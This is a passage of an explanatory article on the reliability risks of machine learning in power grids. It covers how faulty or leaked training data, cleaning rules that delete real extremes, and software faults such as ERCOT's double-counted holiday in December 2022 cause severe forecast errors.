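# Reliability risks of machine learning in power systems: poor training data and unexplained severe errors

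## How machine learning is used to forecast and run power systems

Machine learning builds a predictive model from past examples instead of from equations written by an engineer. Grid operators, power plants and hydropower companies use such models to forecast demand, wind, sunshine and river flow, to monitor machines and, less often, to choose control actions. Short-term demand forecasting with neural networks was one of the earliest uses of machine learning in the field, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*.

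Most of these models are accurate most of the time. The reliability risk comes from *severe errors*, which are large enough to threaten supply, equipment or safety, and which even a model with an excellent average record can make. Faulty or incomplete training data are a common cause, though engineers who investigate do not always find the cause. How such an error can lead to a blackout depends on how a grid works.

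### Why supply must match demand

Grids store little electricity. Batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs hold some, but at every moment the power going into the grid has to equal what customers use plus what the wires lose as heat. The grid's frequency shows whether it does. Large generators on an alternating-current grid spin in step with one another, at a speed that corresponds to 60 hertz in North America and 50 in most other places. If demand exceeds generation, the missing energy comes out of the spinning rotors. They slow down, and the frequency falls at an initial rate of

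$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is generation minus demand, and $S$ is the combined rating of the running machines. $H$ is their inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotors could supply the machines' full rated output. If a grid with 50,000 megawatts of running machines and an $H$ of 4 seconds loses a 1,400-megawatt power plant, the frequency starts to fall at 0.21 hertz per second. If nothing else responded, it would reach 59.3 hertz in a little over three seconds. Around that level, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid.

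Reserves are meant to stop the fall well before that. A reserve is capacity that the operator pays to keep ready, such as a power plant running below its maximum, a battery, or a factory that has agreed to cut its consumption. Some reserves act automatically within seconds because a turbine's control gear opens its valves when the frequency drops. Slower reserves then take over, freeing the fast ones for the next event.

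Operators plan for the grid to withstand the loss of any single component, a rule called the N−1 criterion. They hold at least enough reserve to replace the largest power plant, and they leave spare capacity on transmission lines. When a line fails, its flow shifts immediately to other lines. If one of those was already near its limit, it may trip too and shift its flow onto still more lines. Such a cascade can black out a region within minutes, too fast for people to stop it, so operators have to take these precautions beforehand.

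### From the day before to real time

Staff forecast demand and wind and solar output for each hour of the next day. A scheduling program uses this *day-ahead forecast* to select which power plants to start. Plants are scheduled this early because a large steam plant can need many hours to warm up. On the day itself, operators receive new forecasts and can still start fast gas turbines or buy power from neighbouring systems, usually at a higher price.

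About every five minutes, another program sets the output of each running plant. It solves a version of the *optimal power flow* problem, which is to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the network's physical limits. Between those runs, an automatic controller adjusts selected plants every few seconds to hold the frequency steady. Control room operators watch alarms, approve switching and maintenance, and simulate the failure of each major component. They receive measurements several times per second from the fastest sensors and every few seconds from the ordinary monitoring system.

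### How a model learns from past data

Suppose a utility wants to forecast tomorrow's demand hour by hour. Its staff gather several years of records: the demand, the weather forecast available at the time, the hour, the type of day, and the demand one day and one week earlier. Then they divide the records by date.

The oldest records, say from 2019 to 2023, are the training set. The model starts with arbitrary numbers as its parameters. A training program feeds in the inputs for a past hour, compares the model's prediction with the recorded demand, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times. Staff then use the 2024 records, the validation set, to choose between rival versions of the model, since a version that merely memorised the training years will do badly on a year it was not fitted to. They should use the 2025 records,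 the test set, only once, at the end, to estimate the error to expect in service. If they adjust the model after seeing the test result, the test set becomes a second validation set and the estimated error will be too low.

The data must be split into training and test sets chronologically. Demand at three o'clock closely resembles demand at two, so a random split would put near-copies of the test hours in the training set. Even with a chronological split, the test measures error only for conditions that occurred in the test year. If 2025 had no deep freeze, testing on that year can't measure the model's error during one.

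A neural network is one kind of model among several. It chains together many simple calculations. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a bent function, for example one that replaces every negative sum with zero. With a single layer of such units in the middle, the forecast $\hat{y}$ is

$$\hat{y}=w_2\cdot\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $\sigma$ is the bent function, and $W_1$, $b_1$, $w_2$ and $b_2$ are the parameters that training adjusts. Without $\sigma$ the whole expression would collapse into a straight-line formula. With it, the network can reproduce the U-shaped relation between temperature and demand, which is high in cold weather because of heating and high again in hot weather because of air conditioning. Practical networks have more layers and anywhere from thousands to many millions of weights.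 An individual weight rarely corresponds to anything an engineer could check against the physical grid, such as the capacity of a line.

### Forecasts, recommendations and closed-loop control

The harm an error can do depends less on the model than on how its output is used. A *forecast* is used to set a schedule, and there are usually several hours, as well as other software and reserves, to limit the effect of an error before it reaches the equipment. A *recommendation* goes to an operator, who can reject it if they have time and a reason to doubt it, though how well operators do this is a separate question. In a *closed loop*, the output acts on the system without a person approving each action. A *learned controller* is a model trained on data or in simulation whose output sets or recommends an action. In a closed loop, it might open a switch or discharge a battery, and a wrong output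 would take effect as fast as the equipment can respond.

In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a study of transmission and distribution companies for Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) ranked uses of AI by the consequences of failure, from predictive maintenance (least severe) to autonomous grid control (most severe). They based the ranking on what an attacker could do to each system, but the order should also hold for accidents because it depends mostly on what each system's output can physically change.

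The roles overlap more than their names suggest. Stewart and colleagues describe models that monitor California power lines for signs of fire. The same model's alarm may go to a person or directly trigger a shutdown of the line. Similarly, where short-range wind forecasts feed straight into the five-minute dispatch program, nobody approves each number, so forecasting comes close to control.

### How one forecast error reaches customers

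The path from a bad forecast to a disconnected customer is easiest to follow with numbers. The ones below are invented but plausible.

A model forecasts a peak of 50,000 megawatts for tomorrow evening. The operator schedules plants that can deliver 53,500, which leaves 3,500 megawatts of reserve, and holds 1,400 of that in case the largest power plant suddenly fails. The evening turns out much colder than anything in the training data, and demand reaches 54,500 megawatts, which is 4,500 above the forecast. The other 2,100 megawatts of reserve cover part of the difference, leaving a gap of 2,400. Operators notice the trend in the afternoon and get 1,200 megawatts from fast gas turbines, 500 from neighbouring power systems, and 300 from factories under contract to cut back, but they are still 400 megawatts short.

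The operator has two choices left. It can use the 1,400 megawatts held in reserve for a breakdown, but then losing the largest plant could start an uncontrolled collapse. Or it can order local utilities to disconnect 400 megawatts of customers, usually in rotation. In a severe enough storm the situation is worse, because the cold that raises demand also stops power plants. Demand rose and plants stopped at the same time in the eastern United States in December 2022, when several demand forecasts were far too low.

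The usual measure of accuracy barely registers such an evening. *Mean absolute percentage error* is the average size of the errors, each as a percentage of the actual value:

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|A_t-F_t|}{A_t}$$

with $A_t$ the actual value and $F_t$ the forecast. The error in the example is 8.3%. If the model's error on the daily peak was 1.5% on each of the other 364 days of the year, the annual average rises from 1.50% to 1.52%. A buyer comparing two models on that figure could not tell which of them had failed on the one day that mattered. The measure also treats errors in both directions alike. Forecasting too much demand mostly wastes money on plants that did not need to run, whereas forecasting too little can leave people without power. For wind and solar output it is the other way round, and the dangerous forecast is the one that is too high.

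Reserves are supposed to absorb forecast errors, but operators commonly size them from past years' errors, so an unprecedented error can exceed them. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for about 90% of the state's electricity demand, sets its requirement for reserves and similar services once a year. In an August 2025 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, ERCOT staff acknowledged that setting it annually can at times underestimate what the system needs. They proposed machine learning as part of the remedy, with one model to forecast the need for reserves and another to warn operators of weather in which forecasts tend to go wrong.

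### What is in use, and what is still a trial or a sales claim

The evidence of everyday use is strongest for forecasting. ERCOT runs two learned tools, one for the amount of charge in the batteries on its grid and one for large flexible loads (big consumers that can change their demand quickly). Both update every hour and forecast two hours, one day and one week ahead. The tool averages separate forecasts from seven kinds of model. Another neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. This makes sense because several of the seven rely on decision trees. A single decision tree, or a plain average of many, returns averages of past outcomes, so it cannot predict a value higher than any in its training data.

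In the same white paper, ERCOT's staff wrote that they had already deployed machine learning for forecasting and for detecting anomalies in market prices. But their more detailed account describes the price tool as still under development, with promising early results, while a rule-based system detects the anomalies. The paper lists faster optimal power flow only as a possible future use, and the staff called their assessment of those uses preliminary.

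Other companies are also moving toward using AI, some faster than others. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, covers a forecasting partnership between Google and the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper. Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, in a report with European and American industry groups and the Italian grid operator Terna, more cautiously described utilities as "exploring" AI in forecasting and grid operations.

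Uses of machine learning beyond forecasting vary in how well established they are. The inventory by Stewart and colleagues lists working systems, trials and commercial products together, and several entries rely on material from the seller. The table sorts some of these entries by their supporting evidence, as of September 2025.

| System | What it does | Role | Status and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
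| Southern California Edison, "Orca" | Answers engineers' questions about the company's communications network | Recommendation | In use; the account comes from a technology supplier |
| California's grid operator, "Genie" | Extracts key facts from outage reports and matches them to grid data | Recommendation | Pilot |
| Southwest Power Pool, with Hitachi and NVIDIA | Speeds up studies of new power plants, which take 18 to 27 months | Planning | Pilots planned for winter 2025–26; the saving of "up to 80%" is a projection |
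| Itron smart meters with NVIDIA processors | Local forecasts, voltage adjustment, fault detection | Forecast, possibly closed loop | Manufacturer's announcement of potential uses |
| Google's Tapestry | Adjusts protection settings as the grid changes | Closed loop | Product listing, supported only by the project's own website |

Stewart and colleagues give one example of closed-loop optimisation already in use. Entergy Louisiana uses smart-meter data to find distribution transformers that are close to failure, so that crews can replace them in time. The system has also reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption by automatically rerouting power and isolating faults. Only the rerouting is closed-loop, because the transformer predictions are recommendations that crews must act on. Utilities have also automated rerouting with fixed rules for many years, and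 it is unclear from the account how much machine learning contributed. The evidence is a company blog post and a trade article, and the footnote for the outage figures links to a story about a different grid.

### The Department of Energy's failure modes, and whether its forecast has held

In 2024, the US Department of Energy (DOE) assessed the risks of AI in critical energy infrastructure. Apart from deliberate attacks, it named three ways a model can fail by accident.

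*Bias* is a systematic error that comes from unrepresentative data. A demand model trained mostly on districts with new meters may consistently err in the same direction for districts without them. *Extrapolation* is prediction for conditions outside the range of the training data, as on the cold evening in the example above. *Misalignment* is a gap between the goal set in training and what the operator wants. A forecaster trained to minimise its average squared error is penalised equally for a shortage and a surplus of the same size, though every operator considers the shortage worse. A single severe error can involve all three problems, so these categories are more useful for checking a model before it goes into service than for diagnosing an error afterwards.

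A checklist of failure modes also falls short of a risk assessment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the AI risk assessments that agencies had prepared for each critical infrastructure sector by January 2024. Its report, *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), found that none of them fully addressed the six activities GAO considers the foundation for assessing and reducing such risks.

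DOE also judged in 2024 that autonomous control of the grid was unlikely soon. More than two years later, that still looks right for the control rooms of large transmission grids. Stewart and colleagues found in 2025 that the industry was still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation, for safety reasons. Most of the newer projects have other aims. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported that DOE's Genesis Mission, a federal research programme, funds AI tools for managing grid operations, speeding up connection studies and supporting operators in real time. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, described ERCOT's work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in December 2026, which also concerned planning new connections. DOE's target is to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster.

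Engineers still need to be able to trust planning tools. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year project to build a model that can simulate a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours, or more than 11,000 a second. No engineer will look at more than a tiny fraction of them. The laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* reports that a related learned solver has passed validation on the layout of a real transmission grid. This is a much better test than an invented network, but it is still far from controlling live equipment.

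DOE's judgement is less well supported for local distribution networks, home devices and batteries. Vendors already sell software that dispatches such equipment automatically, and the Entergy case suggests that some systems already act without human approval. However, there is little public evidence about how much of this control uses machine learning or how often it goes wrong.

Utilities are now holding back largely because they lack confidence in the outputs. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported in October that uneven results, and results that nobody can audit, were limiting wider use. One expert told her that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), which drew partly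 on a survey of 110 experts, concluded that grid operators need to change how they organise research and development if they want to adopt AI faster and keep their standards of testing and safety. ERCOT's staff wrote that much of the data their own systems collect is "incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed, and difficult to access", and they thought that this more basic problem should be fixed first.

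## How errors in training data get into grid models

A measurement passes through several machines, and often a few people, between the sensor and the training file, and any of them can corrupt it. Ordinary tests seldom reveal these errors because the test data has usually passed through the same steps as the training data. If both contain the same error, a model that has learned it will still score well.

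Grid models draw on four main kinds of record. Control-system telemetry gives the voltages, power flows and switch positions that substations send to the control room every few seconds. Phasor measurement units are synchronised grid sensors that take around 30 readings a second and stamp each one with satellite time, so that engineers can compare sites hundreds of kilometres apart. Smart meters record what customers use, typically every hour or half hour. Staff record events, such as a line tripping or a transformer failing, and when they happened in event logs. Software then joins these records to weather and calendar data, fills the gaps and removes values that look wrong.

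### Frozen, missing and mis-scaled readings

When a communication link fails, a database may keep storing the last value it received. The data then show constant demand while the temperature falls, and a model trained on them underestimates how much demand responds to cold. Repeated values in the test data can even improve the model's score, because the previous hour's value predicts them perfectly.

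Missing readings can introduce errors when software fills them in. *A Lightweight Multi-View Approach to Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2026) reports that data-collection systems typically substitute the minimum, maximum or average when a sensor fails. If sensors fail more often in storms, filling the gaps with averages makes storms look like ordinary days. Gaps do tend to occur during disturbances. *pmuBAGE* (2022), a project to generate artificial grid disturbances from real ones, started from 704 events recorded by synchronised sensors in the eastern United States. Samples were often missing in the 20 seconds around an event, and the researchers dropped each affected sensor for that event. A model trained on such data learns what disturbances look like only at sensors with complete readings, and a test on the same data excludes the other sensors too.

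The frequency of these faults varies widely. Liang (2026), in *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data*, compiled figures from field studies. An Irish trial was missing 0.03% of its readings, while a British panel of smart-meter homes was missing 17.2% of its expected half-hourly readings. In the British panel, 7.2% of expected daily readings were probably in the wrong unit. At a utility with 178,333 metered premises, 2.1% read zero for a whole year. Some of those premises may have been empty and others may have had dead meters, but it's impossible to tell which from the zero readings alone.

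Liang then tested how such faults affect forecasts in a controlled experiment. Three kinds of model learned to forecast the hourly electricity use of twelve US buildings a day ahead, using data from 2016 for training and from April to December 2017 for testing. Liang added faults only to the training data. Some were single values that were missing, negative or far too high. Others were eight-hour blocks of zeros, frozen readings or readings multiplied by 100, as if someone had confused the units. The table shows each model's error. On the same scale, simply repeating the value from the same hour a week earlier scores 1.04.

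| Model | Clean training data | 108 faulty rows (0.1%) | 1,660 faulty rows (1.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (many decision trees, each correcting the last) | 0.760 | 1.415 | 4.545 |
| Random forest (average of many decision trees) | 0.741 | 1.040 | 3.393 |
| Ridge regression (a straight-line formula) | 0.812 | 1.192 | 2.843 |

One faulty row in a thousand raised the error of gradient boosting by 86%. These models normally train on squared error, so an error 100 times as large counts 10,000 times as much, and a few mis-scaled readings can outweigh months of good ones. All twelve buildings also shared one model, and errors rose even for buildings without any block faults. For an office building with two mis-scaled blocks, the average error rose from 36 to 251 kilowatt-hours.

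The experiment used only twelve buildings with planted faults, and one bad meter matters less in a regional grid's total of many thousands. But it does show why a utility might not notice that faulty data has increased its model's error. Liang could compare the error of 1.415 from the faulty data with 0.760 from the clean data. A utility with only the faulty data could not make that comparison.

### Wrong clocks and wrong labels

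On a 60-hertz grid, the voltage completes a 360-degree cycle in a sixtieth of a second, so if a synchronised sensor's clock is wrong by one millisecond, the angle it reports is wrong by 21.6 degrees. Differences in angle between sites indicate how much power flows between them, so a clock fault looks like a large change in power flow. A model may learn to treat this error as a real disturbance, and a test on readings from the same sensor will not reveal the mistake. *An Open-Access Repository of Synchrophasor Data Quality Examples* lists clock errors, lost satellite signals, lost communication and differences between manufacturers' calculations among the causes of faulty readings. The repository contains labelled examples from two years of data from several US utilities, so that developers can test their tools on real faults.

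Daylight saving can misalign demand and weather data. Suppose a British utility stores demand in local time and weather in universal time. The two match in winter. In summer, demand stamped 15:00 was recorded at 14:00 universal time, but the software pairs it with the weather for 15:00. The model learns that air-conditioning demand rises an hour after the temperature does, when in fact they rise together. The test data contain the same shift, so the error appears only if the live system pairs the times correctly.

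The people who keep event logs may record the wrong time or cause. The US Department of Energy funded eight research teams to analyse data from synchronised grid sensors. *DOE FOA 1861 Research Outcomes* (Biswas, 2022) put the dataset at about 20 terabytes, covering several years and all three US interconnections. One team came from SEL, a maker of grid protection equipment. SEL's *FOA 1861 Final Project Briefing* (2021) called bad data "the biggest stumbling block" in applying machine learning to these sensors and recommended more accurate times in the event logs. If a log records a line failure a few seconds late, a model trained on the moments after the logged time learns to recognise a grid that has already settled.

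*Estimating the electrical power output of industrial devices with end-to-end time-series classification* (2021) used sensors on a combined heat-and-power unit to label its training data automatically, and the labels were wrong whenever the sensors failed. Deep neural networks can fit wrong labels as well as right ones, and a model that does so scores higher if the test labels contain the same errors. For example, if staff habitually log one kind of transformer fault as a line outage, and such cases make up 8% of the test set, a model that is always right scores 92%, while one that repeats the staff's error but is otherwise right scores 100%.

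Poor readings lower accuracy even when the labels are good. *Learning-Based Real-Time Event Identification Using Rich Real PMU Data* (2020) describes a model trained to classify about 4,800 real grid events by type. Its accuracy in testing was 94.6%, but fell to around 80% when 10% of the data had quality problems.

### Unrecorded network changes and artificial data

When an operator disconnects a line, power takes other paths, so the same demand produces different voltages and flows. If the training data doesn't record the switching, a model learns a mix of the two network layouts and is inaccurate for both. The average test error will barely reflect this if the usual layout was in place for most of the test period.

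Such changes happen throughout the day. Li, Drgona and colleagues (2023), in *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning*, examined 24 hours of data from a utility in the eastern United States. They counted 137 changes of status among roughly 17,000 lines and 46 splits or mergers among roughly 20,000 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect). Generators switched on or off more than 300 times.

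The researchers then tested several common anomaly detection methods on simulated data with 13 network layouts. Methods that needed training used only the first ten layouts for it, leaving the last three unseen. Methods that ignored the layout raised false alarms after ordinary switching or gave poor scores on unseen layouts. A method that accounted for the layout avoided both problems, but two of the researchers had helped develop it.

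Researchers who can't get real grid data often make their own, which brings a different risk. Real events are noisy, whereas artificial datasets have clear and easily visible patterns, as *Learning Latent Interactions for Event classification via Graph Neural Networks* (2020) observed in explaining its own model's errors. Artificial demand can be too tidy as well. A common shortcut is to take the average load $\bar{d}_j$ at each point $j$ of the network and multiply all of them by the same random factor:

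$$d_j = c\,\bar{d}_j,\qquad 0.8\le c\le 1.2$$

All customers' demand then rises and falls together. In the real data, Li and colleagues found that daily peaks among about 10,000 individual loads were spread across almost every half hour of the day, with some at one in the morning.

To measure the effect, they trained a neural network to solve optimal power flow, the search for the cheapest settings within the grid's limits, on three kinds of artificial data. All loads were scaled by one shared factor in the first, by a separate factor for each group of loads in the second, and by a separate factor for each load in the third. On realistic load patterns, the network trained with a single shared factor violated the physical limits most, and the one trained with independent factors violated them least. With one shared factor, every training example lies on a single line through the space of possible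 loads. The training data therefore include no case in which the suburbs are at their peak while the factories are shut, and test data generated the same way won't include one either.

Loads in the realistic test data rose and fell in groups, yet training on independently varied loads worked better than training on grouped ones. Covering many load combinations apparently mattered more than matching the real pattern. However, the test networks had only 30 and 57 buses, so the size of the violations is weak evidence of how large they would be on a grid with 20,000.

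### Accurate records of the wrong quantity

A training file can mislead even if every number in it is accurate. Take an invented example. A wind turbine produces 2 megawatts when the wind blows at 10 metres per second. The training data contain 1,000 records at that speed, but in 200 of them the grid operator had ordered the turbine to stop because the power lines were full. A model that minimises squared error learns the average:

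$$0.8\times 2+0.2\times 0=1.6\ \text{megawatts}$$

A prediction of 1.6 megawatts is 20% below what the turbine produces when it is free to run. The test will not reveal this error if the operator stopped turbines equally often in the test year, because 1.6 also gives the smallest squared error there. Training on absolute error would give the median, which is 2 megawatts and correct in this case, but the median would drop to zero if stops made up more than half of the records. A sounder remedy is to record the stop orders and model what the turbine could have produced. In its review of a December 2022 storm, ERCOT (2023) compares its wind forecasts with the output that wind farms could have sustained, and separately reports how much output they had to hold back because of the grid.

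Rooftop solar distorts demand records in a similar way. Suppose customers use 10,000 megawatts at noon and their own panels supply 1,000 of that. The grid's meters show 9,000, so a model learns that sunshine lowers demand by 1,000 megawatts. Once customers have three times as many panels, the meters show 7,000, but the model still forecasts 9,000. A test on the year right after the training data would reveal little of this error, because the number of panels would have hardly changed. For its long-term forecasts, ERCOT (2024) adds past rooftop output back to recorded demand before modelling, then forecasts rooftop output separately and subtracts it.

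Demand records are too low for hours when utilities cut customers off, and this error is most dangerous in extreme cold. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, ERCOT ran short of power and ordered utilities to disconnect customers. Recorded hourly demand peaked at 69,812 megawatts, about 9% below the 76,819 megawatts that ERCOT later estimated it would have reached without the disconnections. Because the records for the coldest hours reflect how much power was available, a model trained on them would learn that demand levels off or falls in a severe freeze. Testing the model on records from the same storm would not reveal the mistake, because those records contain the same error.

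### Cleaning rules that delete real extremes

Engineers who know about faulty readings write rules to remove them, and the rules can do harm of their own. *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025) uses two typical ones. The first flags the demand $L$ at time $t$ on day $d$ if it differs from the value before or after it by more than a set threshold:

$$|L(d,t)-L(d,t-1)|>\alpha(t)$$

The second flags a value that is too far from the recent average for that time of day. Both rules can catch a mis-scaled meter, but they can also flag accurate readings during a cold front. In the December 2022 storm, the temperature at some places in West Texas fell by more than 20 degrees Fahrenheit in less than an hour. Both rules could flag a sharp rise in demand after such a drop. Smoothing out that rise would lead the model to underestimate how much demand severe cold adds. If the engineer applies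 the same rules to the test year, the test also loses the hours that could have revealed the mistake.

Liang's first attempt at cleaning went wrong in much this way. The rules removed 19 rows with planted faults and 22,014 rows of natural readings. They removed 97.9% of one meter's training year because its resolution was so coarse that its readings often repeated for hours. They also removed night readings from buildings that really were idle at night. Forecasts from models trained on the cleaned data were 25% worse than those from models trained with the faults left in. The mistake showed up because Liang had not cleaned the test values.

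A second version, which set the limits separately for each building, kept 93% of the training rows and cut gradient boosting's error from 1.415 to 0.729, slightly lower than with the original data. But Liang designed it two hours after seeing the first result and tested it on the same months, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

### The holiday that ERCOT's forecast counted twice

The software that turns data into a forecast can introduce errors too. In a second invented example, demand on a normal winter weekday would be 73,684 megawatts, and a holiday lowers it by 5% to 70,000. The model has learned this reduction from past holidays. If another part of the program takes off 5% again, the forecast is

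$$0.95\times 70{,}000=66{,}500\ \text{megawatts}$$

which is 3,500 too low. Tests on ordinary days can't reveal the fault, because there is no reduction to repeat. With ten holidays a year, it would raise the annual mean absolute percentage error by at most 0.14 percentage points.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, mainly uses forecasting models that its staff build with software from Itron. A new version of the software went live on 6 December 2022. According to ERCOT's review, the update changed how the software applied holidays, which caused the models to count the usual holiday reduction in demand twice.

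In the days before Winter Storm Elliott was due to reach Texas on 22 December, staff noticed that the forecasts for the 23rd and 24th were obviously too low and switched to a backup from outside suppliers. The backup was less sophisticated and its forecasts were also too low, though ERCOT judged them better than the double-counted ones. S&P Global (2023), citing a presentation by ERCOT forecaster Calvin Opheim, reported that one reason was that the backup system, made by General Electric, could use only one provider's weather forecasts. Opheim said its errors were larger than working Itron models would have made. The cold front reached the major cities several hours early and was more intense than expected, and the backup had no second provider's forecast to compare with the first.

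On 21 December ERCOT forecast a peak of 67,775 megawatts for the next day. Demand reached 73,658 megawatts, so the forecast was too low by 5,883 megawatts, or 8% of actual demand. On the 23rd demand peaked at 73,910 megawatts, and the day-ahead forecast was about 4% too low. In its review, ERCOT does not attribute the larger error, on the 22nd, to the holiday setting, and the mistaken weather forecast probably explains more of that error than the setting does.

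Frank Monforte, Itron's director of forecasting solutions, told S&P Global that "this was not an issue with the software." As he understood it, ERCOT had not had a chance to test the new features thoroughly and therefore chose to use other forecasts. General Electric said it was confident in its software and was helping ERCOT to configure it properly. ERCOT and Itron agree that the Itron models were not in use during the storm and that testing had been inadequate. It remains unsettled whether the change to holidays was a defect or a new feature that ERCOT had not yet adapted its models to.

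The low forecasts did not cause a shortage. Operating reserves never fell below 4,052 megawatts, well above the 2,300 at which ERCOT declares the first level of emergency. Woodfin (2023), in *Review of Winter Storm Elliott*, told ERCOT's board that staff had deliberately prepared for more demand than the models projected. He attributed the low forecasts to the weather, the holiday, and the lack of demand records from times when temperatures were that low and no customers were disconnected.

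ERCOT decided to buy another outside demand forecast and more weather models, develop models for extreme cold, and include holidays and other unusual days in its tests of new software. Including those days would have been the cheapest protection. Itron's software forecasts about 65% of the peak demand of the nine North American grid operators, so a fault in one release could affect several of them at once, though S&P Global reported no double-counting elsewhere. Smaller utilities would have more trouble getting such a fault fixed because, as Stewart and colleagues point out, they often lack the bargaining power to ask suppliers for changes.

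### Data leakage

*Data leakage* is the presence of information in training or testing that would not be available in real use, and it usually makes a model look better than it is. Splitting hourly records at random into training and test sets is one way it happens. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that leakage happens more easily in forecasting than in other machine learning, partly because staff regularly retrain forecasting models on former test data.

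One subtle error is to train a model on forecasts that weren't yet available at the time it is meant to be used. Britain's day-ahead electricity auction, for example, closes at 09:50 UK clock time. To train a model for use just before then, a researcher needs the newest forecast of wind, solar output or demand that existed at that moment. Archives label each forecast with the time its weather model started, but calculating and distributing the forecast takes hours. The forecast based on the 06:00 run of the American GFS weather model comes out at about 09:33 universal time. In winter, that is 17 minutes before the auction closes. In summer, when British clocks are an hour ahead, the auction closes at 08:50 universal time, before the forecast is available. A researcher who asks the archive for the latest run that started before the auction closed will get that forecast in both seasons.

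Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, checked this for 1,734 days. With GFS, the obvious query returned an unpublished forecast on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days, so anyone who checked only a few winter days would have found nothing wrong. The query made the error in GFS demand forecasts at this auction appear 18% smaller than it should have, and 24% smaller in summer. In other cases it made no difference, and in one it made the forecasts look almost 9% worse in summer, so readers can't apply a standard discount to published results. In live use, a model trained this way receives older forecasts than it learned from and may perform worse for no visible reason. Alfalah measured only the inputs, and how much worse a trained model would perform is still unknown.

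Leakage can also make a harmful technique look useful. Researchers often decompose a record of wind or demand into slow and fast components before training. If they decompose the whole record at once, the components in the training period contain traces of later values. Most studies that combine decomposition with wind forecasting do this, according to *Wind Speed Forecasting Based on Data Decomposition and Deep Learning Models* (2024). In *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting* (2020), decomposing the whole record in advance gave the best forecasts of both demand and wind power. Decomposing only the data available at each moment, as a real operator would have to, gave the worst, and for demand it was worse than no decomposition.

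When a model predicts rare events, leakage between training and test data hides its most important weakness, which is larger errors on events it has not seen. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok, 2026) describes models trained to predict the share of customers in each US East Coast county who would lose power, using 28 days of widespread outages from 2018 to 2023. A random split put counties hit by the same storm in both training and test data, and the average error was about 6 percentage points. Withholding each event entirely from training raised the error to between 7.6 and 8.8 points, depending on the inputs. The models consistently beat a simple baseline only for hurricanes, although that baseline is hard to beat because it predicts the average of the test samples themselves, which nobody would know during a storm.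 Even so, an emergency planner who relied on the random split would expect too much of the model in the next storm.

### What good data curation consists of

*Data curation* means selecting, cleaning, labelling, documenting and updating the data. For a power grid, it can start from physics. The current flowing into any junction must equal the current flowing out. If the meters at a substation show 500 amperes arriving and only 470 leaving, then a reading is wrong or the recorded switch positions are. Operators apply the same idea to the whole network with *state estimation*, which searches for the set of voltages $x$ that best fits all the measurements together:

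$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\sum_i\frac{\bigl(z_i-h_i(x)\bigr)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is a measurement, $h_i(x)$ is the value that physics predicts for it, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's normal error. Because there are more measurements than unknowns, a faulty measurement usually stands out by its poor fit. The method requires the correct network layout, which SEL's team did not have, so they could not use classical techniques to find and repair bad sensor data.

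Physical checks also leave gaps. Beliaev, Bogomolov and Umarov, who work for Russia's grid operator, point out in *Application of AI (ML) Tools for Model Validation and Anomaly Detection* (2026) that these checks are hard to apply to non-electrical data. They found that combining traditional checks with machine learning worked best.

Learned checks are most useful for values that are wrong only in context. A reading of zero from a hydropower plant is normal at some times and impossible at others. *Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Gillioz, Dubuis and colleagues, 2026) tested nine algorithms on this problem for 33 power plants in models of the Swiss, Spanish and German grids. Neural networks typically did better than simpler methods. However, the data were artificial, the planted errors were very large, and the team chose its test hours at random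 from the same 20 years as the training hours, the kind of split that misled outage forecasters.

Version records show which data a model could have used at a given time. Alfalah recommends storing when each forecast became available and when it stopped changing, as well as the time on its label. Measured values need version records too. The archive that Alfalah studied overwrote its figures for wind output and demand for up to 32 days afterwards without keeping the earlier ones. An audit can't recover those figures, so a company has to save each version as it arrives. The software also needs a version history, or staff can't connect a sudden change in the forecasts to an upgrade like ERCOT's.

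Every deletion needs a record and a review. Liang's program kept the original data, marked each removed value with a reason, and never used later readings to repair earlier ones. With those records, Liang could trace the failure of the first cleaning rules without rerunning anything. A utility could also copy Liang's comparison by training one model on the raw data and another on the cleaned data, then testing both on recent records that no cleaning rule has changed. Someone who knows the grid should separately review every deleted value from a storm, a holiday or a record peak, because such values are rare and the model has no other data on those conditions.

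The corrected checks still missed 16 of Liang's 108 planted rows because those rows imitated frozen readings on meters that often repeat the same value for longer than eight hours. Nobody can tell from the data alone which repeated values are real, so a technician would have to inspect the meter.

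## Forecasts in conditions the model has not seen

In December 2022, many grid operators besides ERCOT forecast far too little demand, and a double-counted holiday does not explain their errors. Their models were trained on a few years of records that included no days like the ones they had to forecast, so clean data and working software would not have helped much.

Training usually minimises the sum of a model's squared errors on past days

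$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(A_t-f(x_t)\bigr)^2$$

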